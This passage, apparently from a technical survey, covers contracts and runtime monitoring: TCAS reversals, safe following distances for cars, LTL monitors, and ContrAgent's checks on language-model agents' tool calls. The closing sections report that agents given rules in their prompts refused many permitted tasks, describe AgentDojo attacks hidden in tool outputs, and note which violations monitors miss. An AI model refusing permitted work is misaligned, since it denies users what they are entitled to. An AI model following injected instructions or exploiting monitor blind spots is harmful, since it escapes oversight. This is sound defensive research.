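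Version 7.1 detects when two converging aircraft remain within 100 feet of each other in height while one of them fails to respond. It then sends the reversed order to the complying crew. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew would have heard "climb, climb now". The units coordinate reversals, so the Tupolev's order would have changed from "climb" to "descend", which its crew was already doing. This restores a safe pair of actions by giving the deviating aircraft a new duty that fits its behaviour.

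A reversal requires the crew that did nothing wrong to turn a descent into a climb, or a climb into a descent, and to respond within 2.5 seconds instead of five. *Reversing to resolve* (ACAS II Bulletin, 2011) reports that reversals make up less than 1 percent of all orders and calls them the most challenging to fly.

The revision also removed a likely cause of accidental violations. Version 7.0 sometimes told pilots to "adjust vertical speed", which always meant slowing the climb or descent, but some pilots did the opposite by mistake. EUROCONTROL notes that only chance prevented accidents. The revision changed the wording to "level off, level off".

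Lincoln Laboratory compared versions 7.0 and 7.1 using about 8.4 million simulated encounters between two aircraft. A simulation counted as a near-collision if the aircraft were less than 100 feet apart in height at their closest point.

| Simulated case | Near-collisions removed by version 7.1 | Near-collisions added |
|---|---|---|
| both aircraft have TCAS, one pilot ignores it | 648 | 40 |
| only one aircraft has TCAS | 223 | 18 |
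| both aircraft have TCAS, both pilots obey | 0 | 23 |

The last row shows the revision's drawback. In most of the 23 added cases, an aircraft was climbing or descending at 5,000 feet per minute when it received an order to go the other way. An aircraft moving that fast needs time to change direction, and until it does, both aircraft are moving the same way vertically. The system wrongly treats this as disobedience and reverses orders that would have worked. In 21 of the 23 cases, both aircraft also reported their height in steps of 100 feet, a combination that Chludzinski expected to be rare with this version.

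The simulations aimed to provoke failures and included manoeuvres timed to be as awkward as possible, so their counts can't be read as accident rates. Whether the revision prevents more deaths than it causes depends on how often pilots disobey, which the simulations did not measure. The simulated pilots either followed an order perfectly or ignored it. Surprisingly, none flew the opposite way, as the Tupolev's crew did. The evidence for that case comes from EUROCONTROL's reconstruction and other European work.

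The developers dropped some proposed changes. One was meant to prevent harmful reversals when both crews obey, but unexpectedly made those encounters worse. Another changed how early the system checks for compliance and caused more problems than it solved. It is evidently hard to add protection against deviating pilots without harming obedient ones, even with only two aircraft and a few possible orders.

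ACAS X, a newer family of systems, can now be used instead of TCAS. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes it as fully interoperable with TCAS version 7.1 and as issuing fewer reversals and unnecessary alerts.

### How often do pilots comply?

The answer depends heavily on how one measures it. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) examined a year of radar data for EUROCONTROL, covering more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. The data contained 1,176 first orders from the collision-avoidance system TCAS that lasted at least eight seconds, of which 1,032 were of a type they could judge from radar.

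The stricter method compares the aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the order with the speed the order requires. By this measure, pilots followed 38 percent of the orders and flew in the opposite direction on 34 percent. TCAS would be close to useless if crews really did the opposite of a third of its orders.

Most of these "opposite" responses were probably misclassified. Of the 348, 315 were responses to orders to level off, which usually go to an aircraft that is climbing or descending quickly towards its assigned height. Suppose a pilot is climbing at 2,100 feet per minute, roughly the average in such cases, and responds exactly as the international standard expects. The climb rate stays the same for five seconds. The pilot then slows the climb with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, which reduces the rate by about 480 feet per minute each second. Eight seconds after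 the order, the aircraft is still climbing at about 650 feet per minute, so the strict method classes this correct response as opposite, even though the aircraft could be level four seconds later.

After 12 seconds, pilots were following 55 percent of the orders and doing the opposite of 17 percent, which fits this explanation. These figures exclude orders that ended earlier. Michalski and Drozdowski devised a second method that allows for the reaction time, the limit on acceleration and the aircraft's vertical speed when the order came.

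| Response | Strict method, 8 s | Strict method, 12 s | Second method, 8 s | Second method, 12 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| too weak | 24% | 17% | 31% | 28% |
| no response | not a separate class | not a separate class | 9% | 6% |
| opposite | 34% | 17% | 1% | 1% |
| excessive | 5% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

They think the strict method may count too many responses as opposite, and the calculation above suggests they are right. The 1 percent figure is the better estimate of how often crews turn the wrong way.

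Even by the second method, the results for the most important orders are not reassuring. Pilots followed only about a third of orders to climb or descend, like those at Überlingen, and nearly a quarter of these orders produced no measurable response after eight seconds. Of 22 aircraft flying level when TCAS ordered them to climb, 15 showed no response. TCAS changed its first order in 169 cases, but only five of these changes were reversals. Pilots flew two of the reversals as ordered and responded more strongly than required to another. Five cases are too few to calculate a rate, but version 7.1 depends on reversals to protect a crew from someone else's violation.

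Michalski and Drozdowski also measured the height gap between aircraft that passed within one nautical mile of each other. By the strict method, it averaged 407 feet when pilots followed an order to descend, 295 feet when their response was too weak, and 60 feet when they did the opposite. The ranking was the same for orders to climb. These results are consistent with a contrary response being worse than a weak one, although some of the averages rest on only one or two cases.

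A survey of pilots should find fewer violations than radar does, because a pilot who starts the right manoeuvre a little late, or not quite firmly enough, will probably remember having obeyed. Still, Michalski and Drozdowski cite a 2017 survey in which a significant number of pilots admitted that crews often don't follow orders. Their study didn't look into the reasons. The radar data showed plenty of poor responses at high altitude as well as low, although a common belief is that pilots ignore orders at low altitude because they can see the other aircraft.

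The figures also don't measure how often one agent fails another that is relying on it. Both aircraft received an order in only 172 of the 1,084 encounters. In the rest, no second crew was relying on a matching order, and the published rates don't separate the two situations.

One remedy is to let the autopilot carry out the order. TCAS II was designed for the pilot to switch off the autopilot and fly the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that follows the orders itself, which regulators first certified on the A380 in 2009. This mode removes the delay while the pilot reacts. The crew also no longer has to choose between TCAS and the controller in a few seconds, though the pilots can still override the autopilot.

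Flying TCAS orders automatically does not help an aircraft whose TCAS is not issuing any. In two weeks of airline traffic, Michalski and Drozdowski found that 0.6 percent of flights spent at least five minutes with the system set to give alerts only. They believe that in most of these cases the crew had selected the wrong mode. On another 1.4 percent of flights, TCAS was not working, switched off or not installed.

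### A safe following distance for cars

Cars have no shared system that gives them coordinated instructions. A driver has to guess what the others will do, and no way of driving is safe against everything they might do. For example, a car on a busy motorway with vehicles on all sides can't escape if one of them swerves into it.

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), who worked at the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed a set of driving rules called responsibility-sensitive safety. If every road user follows the rules, there are no collisions. If someone breaks them, a collision may happen, but a car that followed them is not to blame. They wanted to prove this partly because of how much driving a statistical test would require. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles to show that a self-driving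 car is as safe as they thought society would demand, and each change to the software could require starting again.

Their best-known rule sets the distance to the car ahead. It uses these quantities:

- v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car may accelerate during the response time.
- b_min is the braking that the rear car promises to reach at least.
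- b_max is the hardest braking that it expects from the front car.

The minimum safe distance is then

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2 b_min) − v_f² / (2 b_max),

or zero if this is negative. The first two terms are the distance that the rear car covers before it starts to brake, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance in which the front car can stop. The calculation assumes the worst on both sides, with the rear car speeding up until the last moment and then braking as gently as its promise allows.

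Comparing where the cars stop is enough as long as b_max is at least b_min. The gap may grow at first, but once it starts to shrink, it keeps shrinking until the rear car stops, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

This is an assume-guarantee contract. The rear car guarantees to start braking within ρ whenever the distance becomes unsafe, and to brake at b_min or harder until the distance is safe again. It assumes that the front car brakes no harder than b_max. In a line of cars, each driver has a duty to the car ahead and another to the car behind, and braking at any rate between b_min and b_max satisfies both.

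Similar rules cover sideways distance, right of way and places with poor visibility. A car that cuts in too closely creates the dangerous situation, so the car behind it is not responsible for being too close.

### When the car ahead brakes harder than assumed

Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h). Let the response time be 1 second, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The rear car may cover 31 metres before it brakes, by which time its speed is 32 m/s, and then needs another 85.3 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore

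31 + 85.3 − 56.3 = 60 metres,

which is a gap of two seconds, about what driving schools teach.

If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², which a good car can do on a dry road, it stops in 45 metres, 11 metres shorter than the formula allowed for. If the rear car does only the minimum its contract requires, it hits the stationary front car at about 42 km/h. The situation is even worse if the front car runs into an obstacle and stops almost at once.

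| What the front car does | Rear car does the promised minimum | Rear car doesn't speed up and brakes at 8 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| brakes at 8 m/s², as assumed | stops just in time | stops with 30 m to spare |
| brakes at 10 m/s² | hits it at 42 km/h | stops with 19 m to spare |
| stops dead against an obstacle | hits it at 94 km/h | hits it at 74 km/h |

The last column shows why a car's duties after another car's violation matter. Under an ordinary assume-guarantee contract, the rear car would have no duties left once the front car exceeded b_max. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues avoid this by adding a rule that a car must avoid a collision if it can do so without causing another one. In the second row, a rear car that can brake at 8 m/s² therefore has to. This doesn't violate the assumptions of the car behind it, which must already allow for braking that hard. In the third row, the rule can't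 prevent the collision.

### Is freedom from blame enough?

A guarantee that a vehicle will never be to blame for a collision is much weaker than a guarantee that it will never be in one. The Boeing's crew at Überlingen followed every order from TCAS, so the weaker guarantee would have held for them even though the planes collided. A fleet of self-driving cars could likewise keep all the rules and still crash often if human drivers regularly did things the rules assumed they wouldn't.

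Blame in the model also differs from blame in ordinary life. The driver who braked at 10 m/s² never agreed to a limit of 8 m/s², and may have been trying to avoid a child. Many courts would initially presume that the driver behind was following too closely. It would be more accurate to say that the rear car's designer made a wrong assumption than that the front driver broke a contract.

The designer could assume harder braking, but allowing for 10 m/s² raises the safe distance from 60 to 71 metres. With cars 5 metres long and spaced at the safe distance, a lane at this speed would carry about 15 percent fewer cars per hour. Other drivers are also more likely to cut into larger gaps, and the self-driving car then has to slow down to open the gap again.

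Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, examine what the formula leaves out. Braking depends on the slope, the curve, the tyres and the road surface, which may differ between the two cars. Suppose the rear car in the example is on a wet patch where it can brake at only 4 m/s², while the front car is on dry road. The front car keeps to the assumed 8 m/s², but the rear car needs 159 metres to stop and has only 116. The rear car has broken its own guarantee, perhaps without being able to know beforehand that it would. Using the worst imaginable value for every quantity would avoid this, but the distances would be too long for normal traffic.

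Defenders of the approach can reply that any driver, human or machine, makes assumptions like these, and that the formula at least makes them explicit. Regulators can argue about whether b_max should be 8 or 10, whereas a driving policy learned from data may contain no such number. I think this reply is correct but incomplete, because the car's safety still depends on how well somebody has measured the behaviour of other drivers.

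Mobileye uses the rules in its own driving systems, and Intel has published an open-source library that implements them. The idea also influenced IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard that lists the kinds of behaviour by other road users, such as braking by the car ahead, that an automated vehicle's safety model must make reasonable assumptions about. Under the standard, developers must assume some limit on the front car's braking, but it leaves the value to them, whether 8 or 10 m/s².

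## What violations can a monitor detect, and how soon?

The safe distance in the previous section depends on the car ahead braking no harder than 8 m/s². No proof can ensure that the car ahead keeps to this limit, but a monitor in the rear car can detect when it doesn't. This kind of check is called runtime verification. It is usually much easier than proving a system correct, because the monitor checks only the one trace that actually occurs, and it also works for agents whose inner workings nobody has modelled. However, the monitor has to check the trace before it is finished, often from incomplete observations.

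### From a formula to a monitor

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart describe a general way to build monitors in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (2011). The designer writes the property as a formula in linear temporal logic, whose operators include "always", "eventually" and "until". After each step, the monitor reports one of three verdicts:

- **False** if every possible continuation of the trace violates the formula.
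- **True** if every possible continuation satisfies it.
- **Undecided** if some continuations satisfy it and others violate it.

Take the promise "no refund until there is an approval". Before either event has happened, "false" would be a false alarm and "true" would be premature, so the monitor needs the third verdict. A program constructs the monitor in four steps:

1. It translates the formula into an automaton that accepts the infinite traces satisfying it, and translates the formula's negation into a second automaton.
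2. In each automaton, it finds the states from which the automaton can still accept some infinite continuation.
3. It makes these the accepting states for finite traces. The first automaton now accepts a finite trace exactly when some continuation satisfies the formula, and the second exactly when some continuation violates it.
4. It converts both automata so that each trace leads to a single state, runs them side by side and merges states that behave alike.

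The verdict is "false" if the first automaton rejects the trace so far, "true" if the second rejects it, and "undecided" if both accept it. The finished monitor for the refund promise has three states. It starts in "undecided" and moves to "true" when the approval comes, or to "false" if a refund comes first. It then stays in that state.

Xiao and colleagues' refund contract has a second clause, which in one example limits each refund to $42. A short session could go like this:

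| Step | Event | "No refund until approval" | "No refund above $42" | Whole guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | agent looks up the order | undecided | undecided | undecided |
| 2 | approval | true | undecided | undecided |
| 3 | refund of $30 | true | undecided | undecided |
| 4 | refund of $50 | true | **false** | **false** |

After the approval at step 2, nothing can break the first clause. Without that approval, the clause would have become false at step 3. The second clause can never become true, because a larger refund could always follow.

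This monitor takes every possible continuation into account, so it reports a violation at the first step after which none can satisfy the formula. Some other methods wait until the events explicitly contradict the formula, so its wording can delay the report. For example, "at every step, either p holds or there is no next step" means the same as "always p", since infinite traces always have a next step. Given the longer wording, such a method needs one more event before it reports that p has failed, and with a more awkward wording of the same property, it never reports the failure.

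In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues tried the construction on 97 formulas from a public collection of real specifications. It produced a useful monitor for 54 of them, nearly always with fewer than 100 states and transitions in total.

### Promises that no monitor can judge

The other 43 formulas each produced a single-state monitor that always outputs "undecided". The liveness property "every request eventually gets an answer" is of this type, because no finite trace can prove that the system has kept or broken it.

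Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation can lead to a definite verdict, and they call a formula monitorable if it has no ugly traces. A monitor can still miss violations of a monitorable formula. For example, "the drone eventually reaches its target" is monitorable because the drone's arrival would give a definite verdict. But if the drone circles for ever, the monitor keeps reporting "undecided" and never detects the violation. A monitor is certain to detect every violation only if the property is a safety property.

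A monitor that keeps reporting "undecided" can therefore be hard to interpret. Suppose a robot must either move for ever or reach a goal, doing nothing but moving and waiting until then. This property is monitorable. Reaching the goal satisfies it, and switching off before the goal violates it. But the monitor will report "undecided" for ever if the robot never stops moving, which satisfies the property, and also if it waits for ever, which violates it.

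A formula that isn't monitorable can still be worth monitoring. Suppose a contract requires an approval before any refund and, eventually, a confirmation after every refund. Once the approval has come, a monitor can no longer reach a definite verdict, so the formula isn't monitorable. The monitor would still detect a refund issued before the approval. In *Towards Partial Monitoring*, Ferrando and Cardoso (2021) argue for using such partial monitors instead of giving up on monitoring these properties.

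Designers can also replace the promise with one that a monitor can judge, most simply by adding a deadline. *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (Paduraru, Bouruc and Stefanescu, 2026) suggests a more flexible test for teams of language-model agents, which may pass a task around without finishing it. The monitor counts the remaining work, for instance by adding up unresolved subtasks, pending approvals and active retries. It reports a failure if this number never falls during a set period and the team hasn't finished. A slow team that is making progress passes this test, but a team that waits a long time for one approval may fail it.

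### The gap between the contract and what reaches the monitor

So far, the monitor has observed every event that the formula mentions. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, examine a common arrangement in which the monitor doesn't observe them all. Engineers prove before deployment that a program meets its contract, then monitor the contract's assumption while the program runs. A failed assumption should then at least trigger an alarm. But the monitor is inside the program, so it receives the environment's input only after a software library has processed it.

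One example is a program that calculates the distance travelled from a stream of GPS readings. The contract requires each line of input to hold one reading, with a time, a latitude and a longitude. The times must never decrease, and the coordinates must lie within their normal ranges. The monitor checks these conditions on the numbers the program reads.

There are two versions of the program, and both work correctly on valid input. One reads a number at a time and skips over spaces and line breaks alike. The other reads a whole line at a time and uses the first three numbers in it. Sokolsky and colleagues consider two ways in which the environment might break the contract:

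| Change in the input | Program reads number by number | Program reads line by line |
|---|---|---|
| a new sensor adds the altitude to each line | wrong distance, and the monitor raises alarms | correct distance, no alarm |
| the line breaks disappear | correct distance, no alarm | **wrong distance, no alarm** |

Suppose the new sensor sends "0 48.1 11.5 520" and then "1 48.2 11.6 530". The number-by-number version reads the first point correctly, but then takes its altitude, 520, as the time of the second point, with latitude 1 and longitude 48.2. These values are all allowed, so the monitor raises no alarm. The program next reads the 11 in 11.6 as the time of the third point, and time appears to run backwards from 520 to 11. The monitor therefore detects the problem one point late. Similar errors soon follow, which shows that the format has changed.

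If the line breaks disappear, the line-by-line version reads the whole journey as one line, uses the first three numbers and discards the rest. Those three numbers are valid, so the monitor reports no violation, and the program calculates a distance from a single point.

The same monitor serves both versions, so what it can detect depends on how the surrounding program reads its input. Sokolsky and colleagues derive the monitor from the program's code, so it expects exactly the values that the program reads. As a result, it can detect an impossible value but not a missing one. Engineers can address this by ending the input with the number of points it should contain, or by putting the monitor in the library, where it receives the raw input. They can also compute beforehand which inputs break the contract without triggering an alarm, though it is harder to work out which of those would do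 harm.

A monitor can partly make up for missing observations if it has a model of how the system works. In Pressure Plate, for example, a monitor that observes only the doors can infer from a closed door that the agent holding it open has left the plate. TCAS version 7.1 also infers from an aircraft's movement that its crew has not obeyed an advisory. *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability* (2024) shows that such knowledge can also lead to earlier verdicts, since it rules out some ways the run could continue. But the verdicts then depend on the model being accurate. If a door is stuck closed, the monitor will wrongly report that the agent left the plate.

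### Detecting that a verified model no longer fits

A monitor can check whether the model assumed in a proof fits real events. *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification* (Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues, 2018) uses the same description of the environment first to verify a cruise-control agent and then to monitor whether real events fit that description.

The agent receives four facts: whether it is safe to accelerate, whether the car is at the speed limit, whether the driver is braking and whether the driver is accelerating. When any combination of these facts could occur, the verification program had to explore 949 states, which took about 20 minutes. Ferrando and colleagues then assumed that the driver accelerates only when it is safe, and never while braking. Under that assumption, the program had to explore only 355 states, which took less than five minutes.

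They also changed the agent so that it could no longer override the driver. They wanted to prove, roughly, that if the car ever believes it is safe, from that point on it will always eventually either believe this again or brake. This property doesn't hold for the changed agent if the driver can do anything, because a driver who keeps accelerating in an unsafe situation prevents the car from braking. It does hold under the assumption, so the verification succeeded.

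In a simple motorway simulation, a driver could cause a crash by accelerating when it was unsafe. The monitor logged the broken assumption the moment the driver accelerated. If this happened during testing, the designers would need to correct the model and repeat the proof. On the road, the car could hand control to a human or a failsafe system if there is still time.

### What local monitors miss

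One monitor that observes every agent can become a bottleneck, and in many systems no single place receives all the events. Each agent can have its own monitor instead, but violations can then go unnoticed, as *Decentralizing MAS Monitoring with DecAMon* (Ferrando, Ancona and Mascardi, 2017) shows with two simple examples.

Alice and Carol are writing a paper with their colleague Bob and their supervisor Dave. They agree that if the experiments go well, Alice will ask Dave to meet, and otherwise Carol will ask Bob. If both send their messages, they break the agreement. But each person's monitor observes one message that the person was allowed to send or receive, so none of the four monitors raises an alarm.

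In the other example, Alice must submit the paper before Carol tells Dave that it is finished. Carol's monitor doesn't observe the submission, so it can't determine whether Carol sent her message too early.

DecAMon, a program by Ferrando and colleagues, works out which agents must share a monitor. It looks for pairs of events that exclude each other or must happen in a set order, but have no agent in common. For every such pair, one monitor must cover at least one agent from each event. In the first example, it is enough for one monitor to cover Alice and Carol, Bob and Dave, Alice and Bob, or Carol and Dave. Ferrando and colleagues prove that with such a grouping, the separate monitors together detect a violation of these exclusions and orderings exactly when a central monitor would.

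Some protocols need no shared monitors, for instance if one agent takes part in every exchange. Others allow many ways to group agents under shared monitors, and DecAMon found 5,632 for one protocol with 15 agents. It took two minutes to list them all, but 9 milliseconds to find the first. The groups can become large if sending and receiving a message count as separate events. If Alice writes to Bob and then to Carol, all three need the same monitor, because Bob's monitor alone can't establish that Alice sent the message Bob received. Designers can relax this requirement if they trust the network.

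In the two-agent game, separate monitors cannot detect the unsafe pair (1,1), because each observes only one agent's choice. A contract helps because agent 2's monitor can check the promise "always 0" without information about agent 1. Monitors can check Adalat and colleagues' other obligations in the same way, provided that each agent's monitor can observe the facts its agent's obligation refers to.

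### Monitors that exchange messages

If the property can't be divided this way, the monitors can communicate. In *Decentralised LTL Monitoring*, Bauer and Falcone (2011) consider a warning that should come on when a car is moving fast and someone isn't wearing a seat belt. Each seat has its own sensors, and sending every reading to a central computer would burden a network that the brakes may also need.

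In their method, each monitor keeps a formula for what remains to be checked. It fills in what it can observe, rewrites the rest as conditions on past steps, and sends these to another monitor that can check them. Suppose both agents in the two-agent game choose 1 at step 5. Agent 1's monitor has observed half of the forbidden pair, so it sends agent 2's monitor the condition that agent 2 also chose 1 at step 5. Agent 2's monitor has stored that choice and reports the violation at step 6. If agent 1 had chosen 0, its monitor would have had no condition to send.

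With n components, the verdict comes at most n steps later than a central monitor's. Bauer and Falcone tested 1,000 random formulas on three components. On average, the verdict was delayed by about half a step or less, and the monitors sent about a quarter as many messages as central monitoring would have needed. For two common types of requirement, that an event never happens or that it does happen, they sent about 8 percent as many.

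These results assume that all components share a clock and that every message arrives by the next step. *Efficient and Generalized Decentralized Monitoring of Regular Languages* (2014) extends the method to another class of properties, for which the limit of n steps holds if the monitors communicate as often as events arrive and each can start sending messages by itself. In Pressure Plate, even a verdict that is one step late can come after the violation, because a holder that leaves its plate can trap the runner within a single step.

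### Tracing a failure to the component that caused it

A monitor that checks only the requirement for the whole system can detect a failure, but it can't identify which agent was responsible. *A Compositional Approach to Diagnosing Faults in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Graebener, Incer and Murray, 2025) uses the components' contracts to find out. When the software combines these contracts into one for the whole system, it records which clauses each system-level guarantee came from. After a failure, it uses these records to trace the violated guarantee back to those clauses.

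Their worked example has three components:

| Component | Assumes | Guarantees | Logged value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | its input is between 0 and 2 | its output a is at most 2 | a = 2 |
| 2 | its input is between 0 and 2 | its output b is at most 3 | b = 7 |
| 3 | a and b are at most 5 | its output o is at most a and at most b | o = 3 |

The system as a whole guarantees that o is at most 2, and the log shows 3. Both inputs were 1, so they were within the allowed range. The search goes as follows:

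1. The system's guarantee came from two clauses, "a is at most 2" and "o is at most a". The first held and the second failed, which points to component 3.
2. Component 3 assumed that b is at most 5, but b was 7. Its assumption failed, so its contract excuses it.
3. That assumption relied on component 2's guarantee that b is at most 3. Component 2 broke this guarantee although its own assumption held, so component 2 is at fault.

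The result follows from the definition of a contract, but it may be incomplete. A high value of b doesn't explain why component 3 produced an output larger than a, so component 3 may be faulty too. Graebener and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't tell whether a component whose assumption failed is also faulty itself. The method also misses faults that never violate a system-level guarantee, for instance because two faults cancel out.

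A larger example is loosely based on Alice, a self-driving car that the California Institute of Technology entered in a 2007 competition. When Alice braked at a junction, its laser sensors tilted towards the ground and briefly lost track of the cars already waiting there. When the sensors detected them again, the software treated them as new arrivals, and Alice drove into the junction ahead of them. Graebener and colleagues modelled three components, for perception, planning and movement, and added hundreds of irrelevant clauses. In the simulated failure, the car broke five of the 212 system-level guarantees. The method traced the cause to perception by checking 50 of the 656 component-level clauses. An engineer could check all 656 by computer, but might then investigate breaches unrelated to the failure.

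### ContrAgent: checking the tool calls of language models

Xiao and colleagues apply many of these ideas in ContrAgent, a system that checks a language-model agent's sequence of tool calls against temporal contracts. A language model helps write the contracts beforehand, and humans review them. The checks use no language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict.

For every contract, ContrAgent runs one monitor for the assumption and another for the guarantee. The assumption may mention only facts that the environment decides, such as tool results, user messages, permissions and the actions of other agents. The two monitors together give one of three verdicts:

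- **IDLE** means that the assumption has permanently failed, so the agent owes nothing under this contract.
- **FAIL** means that the agent has permanently broken its guarantee and the assumption has not permanently failed.
- **ACTIVE** covers every other case, including one in which the agent still has a duty to perform.

The final verdict on a recorded session also counts unmet duties as failures, but it ignores the order of events. If an agent refunds too much at step 4 and the policy service first supplies invalid data at step 6, the verdict is IDLE because the assumption failed at some point in the session. Abadi and Lamport's stricter rule would excuse the agent only if the assumption had failed before the refund. Live checking avoids this problem because it reports the first violation as soon as it happens.

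Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent live on SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks in seven fields, including banking and healthcare. Company rules permit some tasks and forbid others. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, with 40 tasks per field. ContrAgent could block the agent's calls.

| Set-up | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks correctly refused or blocked | Extra time per task |
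|---|---|---|---|
| agent without the rules | 91% | 32% | none |
| rules in the agent's prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.9 s |
| second language model checks each call | 24% | 98% | 1.3 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.1 s |

The rules in the prompt made the agent refuse many permitted tasks, especially when there were ten or more rules, in which case it completed only 18 percent of the permitted tasks. On a weaker model, the prompt's score on forbidden tasks fell from 94 to 45 percent, while ContrAgent's stayed at 98 percent.

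The contracts detected a smaller share of violations in a replay of recorded sessions from 23 models. Across 5,435 unsafe sessions, they detected 75 percent overall and only 55 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is hard to reconcile with the 98 percent in the live test. Better observation would hardly have helped, since the overall detection rate rose by only 0.3 percentage points when Xiao and colleagues corrected the most influential observed fact in every session. They attribute the remaining misses to violations that the contracts didn't cover.

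Another test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides an attacker's instructions in e-mails, search results and other tool outputs. The contracts forbid calls with side effects if the target, such as a recipient's address, came from a tool output and isn't legitimate for the task. In replays from 22 models, the contracts would have reduced the share of successful attacks from 18.0 to 5.3 percent, while wrongly stopping 0.8 percent of harmless tasks. The list of legitimate targets came partly from the benchmark's reference solutions, which a real deployment wouldn't have.

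On GPT-4o alone, ContrAgent reduced the share of successful attacks from 47.7 to 11.1 percent. A filter that uses a language model to remove unneeded tools reduced it further, to 6.8 percent, and the agent completed just as many harmless tasks. But the filter took about half a second per call, compared with 0.16 milliseconds for ContrAgent. A version of ContrAgent that learned from recorded attacks reached 0.8 percent, though only on the attacks it had learned from.

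The attacks that ContrAgent missed are another case of the observation gap. In 82 percent of them, the agent made no malicious tool call. For example, the attack might only distract the agent or affect what it wrote in its reply. In the remaining 18 percent, the agent made a harmful call in which every value was legitimate.

ContrAgent was also tested on 571 recorded conversations from R-Judge, a benchmark of risky agent behaviour. It detected 87 percent of the unsafe ones, and 97 percent of its alarms were correct. Its combined score was 91.8 percent, compared with 74.4 for GPT-4o and about 89 for the human baseline. AgentAuditor, which uses a language model with a memory of earlier cases, scored higher still.

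Low false-alarm rates like those on AgentDojo probably depend on contracts written for the specific tasks. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Basagiannis and colleagues (2026) also replayed sessions from AgentDojo and another benchmark through formal monitors. Their generic rules raised alarms on 29.3 percent of harmless runs, according to *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026).

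Even a correct alarm may concern something trivial. In Xiao and colleagues' last experiment, on the customer-service benchmark τ²-bench, Claude 3.7 got the right result in all four attempts on 25 to 60 percent of tasks, depending on the field. When success also required following every monitored rule, the figure was zero in all three fields, because nearly all of the otherwise successful sessions broke a rule against writing to the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. With that rule excluded, the figures were 59, 26 and 19 percent. The verdict FAIL doesn't distinguish a breach like this from a refund to the wrong person, so designers have to decide separately which violations matter.

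## When can a monitor prevent harm instead of reporting it?

Whether a monitor can prevent a violation depends on which events it can stop and how much time it has. ContrAgent could stop a forbidden refund because each tool call waited for the monitor's verdict. In Pressure Plate, a monitor that finds the door already closed can only report that the runner has no way back.

### Mechanisms that can only halt a program

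Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), analysed the simplest kind of enforcement. A mechanism watches a program step by step and terminates it if the next step would break the policy. Firewalls and most protection in operating systems work like this. Schneider proved that such a mechanism can enforce only safety properties, for these reasons:

1. The mechanism observes a single run, so the policy must judge each run by itself. This excludes many rules about secrecy, because whether an output reveals a secret depends on what the output would have been in other runs.
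2. The mechanism has no information about future steps. The program might stop at any moment, so the mechanism can't let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will put it right.
3. The mechanism must reject a bad run after finitely many steps, since a termination that never comes prevents nothing.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property.

In one of Schneider's examples, a seller who has received a payment is forbidden to do anything except deliver the service. The mechanism can stop the seller from doing anything else, but it can't make the seller deliver, and a seller who stops working never breaks the rule.

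Some safety properties also can't be enforced by terminating the program. Suppose nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. This is a safety property because a wait that exceeds the limit is a definite violation. But terminating the program doesn't prevent the violation, because time keeps passing and the wait continues. If the limit is measured in the program's own steps instead of seconds, termination works because no further steps occur.

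Adding a deadline to a promise lets a monitor detect that an answer is late, but a monitor that can only halt the program can't make the answer arrive on time.

### Suppressing and inserting actions

*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) describes mechanisms that can do more than halt a program. Some can drop single actions and let the program continue, others can insert actions of their own, and edit automata can do both.

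Good enforcement must meet two requirements, soundness and transparency. Soundness means that the actions that get through always obey the policy. Transparency means that the monitor preserves the meaning of any run that already obeys the policy. Without transparency, a mechanism could enforce nearly any policy by blocking everything. What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on how it can react and, as *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) notes, on how freely it may alter runs that were already valid.

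Their example of insertion is a San Francisco cable car, where passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. If a passenger boards without showing a ticket, the mechanism inserts the action "show the ticket to the driver". Showing a ticket twice does no harm, so the mechanism doesn't need to predict whether the passenger would have shown it later. A mechanism that can only halt would have to either risk giving a free ride or turn away a passenger who might have shown a ticket later.

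Being able to insert and suppress actions helps a monitor less when actions can't be delayed. Suppose the monitor must pass on each action of a valid run, unchanged, before the program takes the next. Ligatti and colleagues prove that, if the program may attempt any sequence of actions, such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety properties, just like a monitor that can only halt the program.

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can delay a program's actions. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) describes a mechanism that holds back a program's actions while the program continues as if they had happened, then releases them once the whole sequence is valid. For example, it can enforce the liveness property that a program that does anything must eventually carry out an audit, by withholding every action until the audit occurs.

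The properties that this method can enforce are called renewal properties. An endless run satisfies such a property exactly when the run so far is valid at infinitely many points. The rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens isn't a renewal property. A program could close every file but always open the next one before closing the last, so that at least one is always open. The mechanism would then hold back a valid run forever.

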